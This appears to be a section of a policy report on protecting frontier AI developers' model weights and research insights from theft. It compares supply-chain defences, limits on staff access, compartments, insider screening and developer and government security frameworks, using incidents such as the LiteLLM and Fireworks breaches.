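A single security level for a whole company can also hide its weakest part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a developer might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. They think most frontier developers might already take the measures in ISL1 and ISL2, and describe ISL3 as a more substantial step. A developer could therefore be close to SL3 for its weights and still at ISL2 for its insights, and a criminal group that couldn't steal its model might still be able to steal its training methods.

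## Which defences close which routes, and what do they cost?

A developer has to pay for several kinds of defence, because a measure that stops one route may do nothing about another. A tampered package works only if the developer installs it, while a dishonest researcher can use the access that comes with the job.

### Controlling outside software

The simplest protection against a tampered package is version pinning. The developer lists the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones, and the installer ignores anything newer. Whoever controls a project may be able to reuse an old version name for different code, so careful developers also record each file's hash. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include pinning in ISL3 and want a review before every update, which is a lot of work for a developer with thousands of packages.

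A developer can also set a minimum age for the package releases it installs, as OpenAI began to do after the Axios incident. A seven-day minimum gives outside researchers a week to notice anything wrong.

Some code has to run before anyone knows whether it is safe, such as when a researcher wants to try a new open model. At ISL3, staff copy unfamiliar code into an environment that holds no secrets, so any malware that runs there has no keys or research to steal. They do the copying there too, because flaws in the copying software can let malicious code run before anyone opens the project. This takes the researcher some time, and they will eventually want to use the code with real data.

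Short-lived credentials can protect staff access as well as publishing. An engineer who needs to repair a server gives a reason, such as a support ticket, and gets access for perhaps an hour. The weakness TanStack discovered applies here too, because malware may already be running when the system creates the credential.

Signed build records let a customer check how a package was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework that began at Google, sets out what such a record should contain. The build system records which source code it used and how it turned that code into the package, then signs the record. A related open standard, in-toto, can cover a whole chain of steps, such as testing and packaging, and specify who was allowed to carry out each one. A customer's installer can use these records to reject a package that didn't come from the project's usual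 build system.

RAND asks for SLSA's third level at SL4 but calls it "far from a guarantee". A package can meet the standard while its dependencies don't, and the record won't reveal malicious code that the project's own programmers put in the source. SLSA and in-toto suit AI models even less well. A model can be derived from several others, made by different organisations, through steps that give different results each time. Cesarano and Monperrus say that neither framework can represent such a history.

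An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package in a product. It does not stop attacks by itself, but when a tampered package is reported, a developer with an up-to-date inventory can look up the affected machines instead of asking every team.

#### Testing them on LiteLLM

The table shows what each measure would probably have done in the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, which began with a compromised security scanner. The author inferred these effects from the published accounts.

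| Measure | At LiteLLM | At a company that used LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Stops it: the pipeline keeps using the old scanner | Stops it |
| Seven-day minimum age | Stops it: the scanner's compromise was five days old | Stops it |
| Separate environments | Stops it: the scanner can't read the publishing credentials | Limits it to the keys in that environment |
| Short-lived credentials | Limits it: the thief must act while the pipeline runs | Limits it: stolen keys soon expire |
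| Signed build records | No effect on the theft | Stops it, if the installer rejects packages without a record |
| Inventory of components | Limits it: staff find the bad scanner sooner | Limits it: faster clean-up |
| Two-person approval of releases | No effect: the attackers uploaded straight to PyPI | No effect |

The table does not show that pinning fails when the pinned version is itself malicious. This might have happened to a company that installed LiteLLM for the first time that morning.

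In the October attack, LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version, so customers who checked only for a valid signature would have accepted it. Pinning the package version or requiring a minimum release age would still have kept it out.

### Waiting for updates also delays repairs

The malicious releases of torchtriton, LiteLLM, TanStack and Axios were all gone within about five days, so waiting seven days before installing new releases would have avoided them. It would not have helped against the backdoor in XZ Utils, which nobody reported for about a month, or the malicious SolarWinds updates, which went unnoticed for about nine months.

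Waiting also works only if someone else examines the new release in the meantime. Security companies scan the registries whether or not customers install anything. But the March attack on LiteLLM came to light because a user's computer crashed, and if every user had waited a week, that crash would have happened a week later.

Security fixes also arrive as new releases, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw that was fixed. A company that waits to install the new version therefore remains exposed to a flaw that is now public.

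RAND's deadlines for security updates leave little room to wait before installing them. SL2 requires installation within seven days on staff devices and 21 days on production systems. SL3 shortens the limits for critical updates to two days and seven days, respectively. A developer that waited at least seven days before installing any update would therefore miss the SL3 deadline for critical updates on staff devices by at least five days.

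One compromise is to hold back ordinary releases but let security fixes through once a specialist has reviewed them. The review is needed because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, but it takes the specialist time. If 1% of the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's stand-in for an AI developer needed an urgent fix in a given week, specialists would have to do about 115 reviews.

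### Giving vendors less

Sherman recommends a "Know Your Supplier" policy, in which a developer finds out who supplies its data and tools and checks that they have good security. RAND goes further at SL3, where any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer.

Few data contractors could meet that rule if developers took it literally. RAND's SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. A contractor with 100 employees would have to put at least 24 of them on security.

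A cheaper defence is to send vendors less information. A developer can order tax problems without telling the vendor how badly its current model does at tax, delete shared files when a job ends, and issue access keys that open only one folder and expire after a week. Some vendors still need sensitive data to do their work. For example, an inference provider has to process its customers' questions. Confidential computing can hide those questions from the provider's staff, but only within the limits that TEE.fail exposed.

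The breach of Fireworks AI shows what these measures could do. The key that led the intruder to Cursor's session records was already read-only. An expiring key would have limited the attack, though an intruder inside Fireworks might have collected its replacement. Removing the passwords from the records would have blocked this path to Cursor's extension marketplace. Deleting the records from 2025 would have removed most of what the intruder read.

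Cursor and Uber couldn't have kept the intruder out of Fireworks by improving their own systems. But Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials the day before the intruder entered Uber's storage. A contract requiring a same-day warning could have given Uber time to cancel the credentials for its storage, if Fireworks already suspected they were at risk.

Pinned versions and build records would have done nothing about the theft from Fireworks, because the intruder used valid keys.

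### How many people should be able to reach the weights?

At SL3, nobody can simply open the weights file and copy it. RAND describes three ways for researchers to work under this restriction. They can use an approved program that runs the model and returns only its results. They can run any code on a server that lets out very little data. Or they can work freely with the weights on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

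RAND would let up to 100 people use the server with limited output and 50 use the isolated network. Only 20 could copy the weights, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

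The first group of defences helps because the risk rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance per year of stealing or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one such case in a year is about 2% with 20 people, almost 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000.

But the number matters less if a dishonest person can't carry the file away, so RAND sees better interfaces as a way to ease the dispute. However, much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights. Developers would have to rebuild those tools or use them only in the isolated room.

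The experts also disagreed about limits on output. Some thought them a very useful protection that would barely affect normal work, and others thought them ineffective and harmful. RAND's examples show how hard it is to choose a limit. It suggests letting out less than 1% of the size of the weights per year in total, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model, but also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. A single researcher could therefore let out 12 gigabytes a year, which exceeds the total.

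Two-person approval protects the software that guards the weights. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October had three engineers' tokens and got past a two-person rule that had no such wait.

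### Splitting knowledge into compartments

These limits don't protect an insight that fits in a few sentences. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, which divide secrets between groups so that few people know all of them.

In an invented example, one team at a company has found a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

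At ISL2, the recipe team's leader gives Dr. Chen a summary instead of the recipe itself. At ISL3, someone cleared to see the recipe writes the summary, and the company's systems log the transfer and flag it as the first between those two teams. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. Each team's files also have separate encryption keys, so an intruder who controls all her team's servers still can't read the recipe. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people hand her the summary on a physical device.

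A planted hire at ISL4 could therefore steal from only one compartment. But compartments also hinder research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. Dr. Chen, for example, might have spotted a flaw in the recipe if she had seen it. ISL5 also bans remote work on insights and restricts travel, and staff may have to live on site.

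### From SL3 to SL5

RAND's demands on suppliers and staff rise steeply. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Track everything installed and block known problems | Run only approved programs, with SLSA level 3 for all software | Build it in-house or get it from an extremely reliable source |
| Hardware | Buy from reputable makers | Audit the code inside every device | Build it in-house or use makers under continuous vetting |
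| Staff | Check everyone's background; rescreen people with sensitive access every six months | Add monitoring and integrity tests, with a reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff | Let nobody work alone with the system; protect key people physically |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold after all the others had failed.

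Even SL4 would change how a developer works. RAND says popular machine learning platforms have so many dependencies that they would probably fail a strict review, so a developer would have to secure them at great effort or write its own. It also says the gap in hardware auditing is particularly large for GPUs and network cards.

RAND (2024) wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It also listed seven priorities as first steps, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and running insider threat programmes. None was in wide use, but RAND judged that companies could adopt them all within a year.

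RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns SL3 into 262 specific controls against 31 kinds of attack and estimates that a developer could introduce them in six to twelve months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 data centres that could run finished models and says proven technology is enough to build them now. Some of their connections would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction.

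The plan for such buildings addresses only part of the 2024 objection. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials rather than general use, because they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The plan is also for running models. Researchers who change their code every day couldn't easily train the next model with fixed software.

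The risk of slowing development helps to explain why developers haven't gone further. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said better protection would mean isolating systems, tightening supply chains and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow the companies' work on new models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Her comments came from the Financial Times report of December 4, which Reuters could not independently verify, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

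RAND's levels mainly concern theft. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on the sabotage of models, recommends many of the same controls, such as strict access rules and logs that nobody can alter. It adds data auditing, which means filtering poisoned examples out of training data and tracking where the data came from.

### Should a company screen its staff for foreign ties?

The strictest demands on staff are also the most disputed. At ISL4, a security team combines records of building entry, travel and unusual meetings with the contents of employees' communications to look for signs of trouble. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report any relationship that could expose them to pressure. ISL5 limits certain insights to people within one country's clearance system, such as cleared "U.S. persons", and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff.

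There are good reasons to watch for insiders. Linwei Ding copied Google's documents for about a year, and a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives who live there. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking secrets, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of the cases. That finding supports giving colleagues an easy way to report concerns, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a background check at hiring would have worked.

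Critics object that screening can turn into suspicion of whole nationalities, and they point to the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice started in 2018 to fight economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases against 148 people, 88% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Some of the others concerned academics accused of hiding links to China. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though many cases were still open. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest.

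The department ended the programme in February 2022. Its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said that he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

The programme may also have driven researchers away. Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities. In their results, published in 2023, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, and those who thought about leaving did not necessarily go. The survey also concerned criminal investigations of academics, so it is only indirect evidence about screening by a private company.

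AI developers would have a lot to lose if the effect were similar. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States.

Nationality is also a poor filter for spies. The North Korean workers who got jobs at American companies used Americans' identities, so a rule against hiring foreigners would not have stopped them. Levandowski, who stole from Google's self-driving car project, took the secrets to another American company. Even a much better test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of them spies, and a test that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The test would flag four spies and about 100 innocent people.

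American law also limits such rules. Employers generally can't reject people for their national origin, or reject permanent residents for being citizens of other countries, unless a law or government contract requires it. A developer that wanted ISL5's clearance rule would therefore probably need the government's involvement, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest.

The alternative to nationality checks is to judge people by what they do and limit what they can access, with the same rules for everyone in the same job. At ISL3, software flags activity that is unusual for an account, such as a sudden rise in downloads or access to an unfamiliar project. ISL4 adds compulsory holidays and job rotation, because a colleague who takes over someone's work may discover what that person was hiding. Many of these measures also catch outsiders who have stolen an employee's password, which nationality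 checks can't do.

Rules based on conduct have drawbacks too. Ding got past a system that looked for suspicious copying, and a requirement to report foreign relationships falls hardest on immigrants even if it applies to everyone. Records of what employees read and write give thieves another store of secrets to steal. Close monitoring can also frighten people who want to report their employer's misconduct, so ISL2's protection for whistleblowers matters more as monitoring increases.

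The case for screening people with access to model weights is strong, but the evidence supports basing checks on a person's job rather than their nationality. A developer that excluded people of a particular nationality would lose many of its best researchers and still miss most of the insiders in the known cases.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links a model's abilities to the security it needs. The frameworks are hard to compare because they describe attackers differently.

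Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025 contained the exception for insiders that AI Lab Watch called dubious. It also excluded state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, including those that recruit an employee or use new methods of attack. The excluded attackers are those RAND puts at OC4 and OC5, along with some insiders from OC3. Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic again acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not enough against sophisticated insiders and government hackers using advanced techniques. The company said it was investing in better safeguards and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

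OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists types of control, such as access management and supply-chain security, for models with "High" capability. It doesn't set a RAND level, so outsiders can't easily tell which states or insiders the controls should be able to stop.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could therefore follow the recommendation for a model that helps with biological weapons and still have no specific defence against its own staff. Google DeepMind also says such measures are worth much less if other developers don't adopt them, because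 a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere.

### What governments ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, each developer should set a security goal that covers outside attackers without state backing, insiders and any other attackers it expects. The measures include background checks for employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, and checks of training data for tampering.

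The code directly addresses insiders and poisoned data, but it sets no numbered security level. Because it refers only to "other expected threat actors", developers can decide how far to defend against states. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and alteration by insiders or outsiders, but it sets no minimum standard for that protection.

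Official advice on AI supply chains is more specific, but companies don't have to follow it. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which recommends recording where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. For datasets that are lists of web addresses, a hash made when the list was compiled lets a developer reject a page altered since then, but doesn't help if the page was already poisoned. Australia's cyber security agency followed in October 2025 with guidance that also covers models, software, hardware and outside services.

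RAND presents its levels as guidelines and says they should not be treated as legal requirements. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A 2025 RAND study drew lessons for AI developers from how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries came to follow security standards. Those industries had compliance regimes to enforce their standards. Most of what AI developers have promised about state attackers and insiders is still in documents that they wrote themselves and can change.
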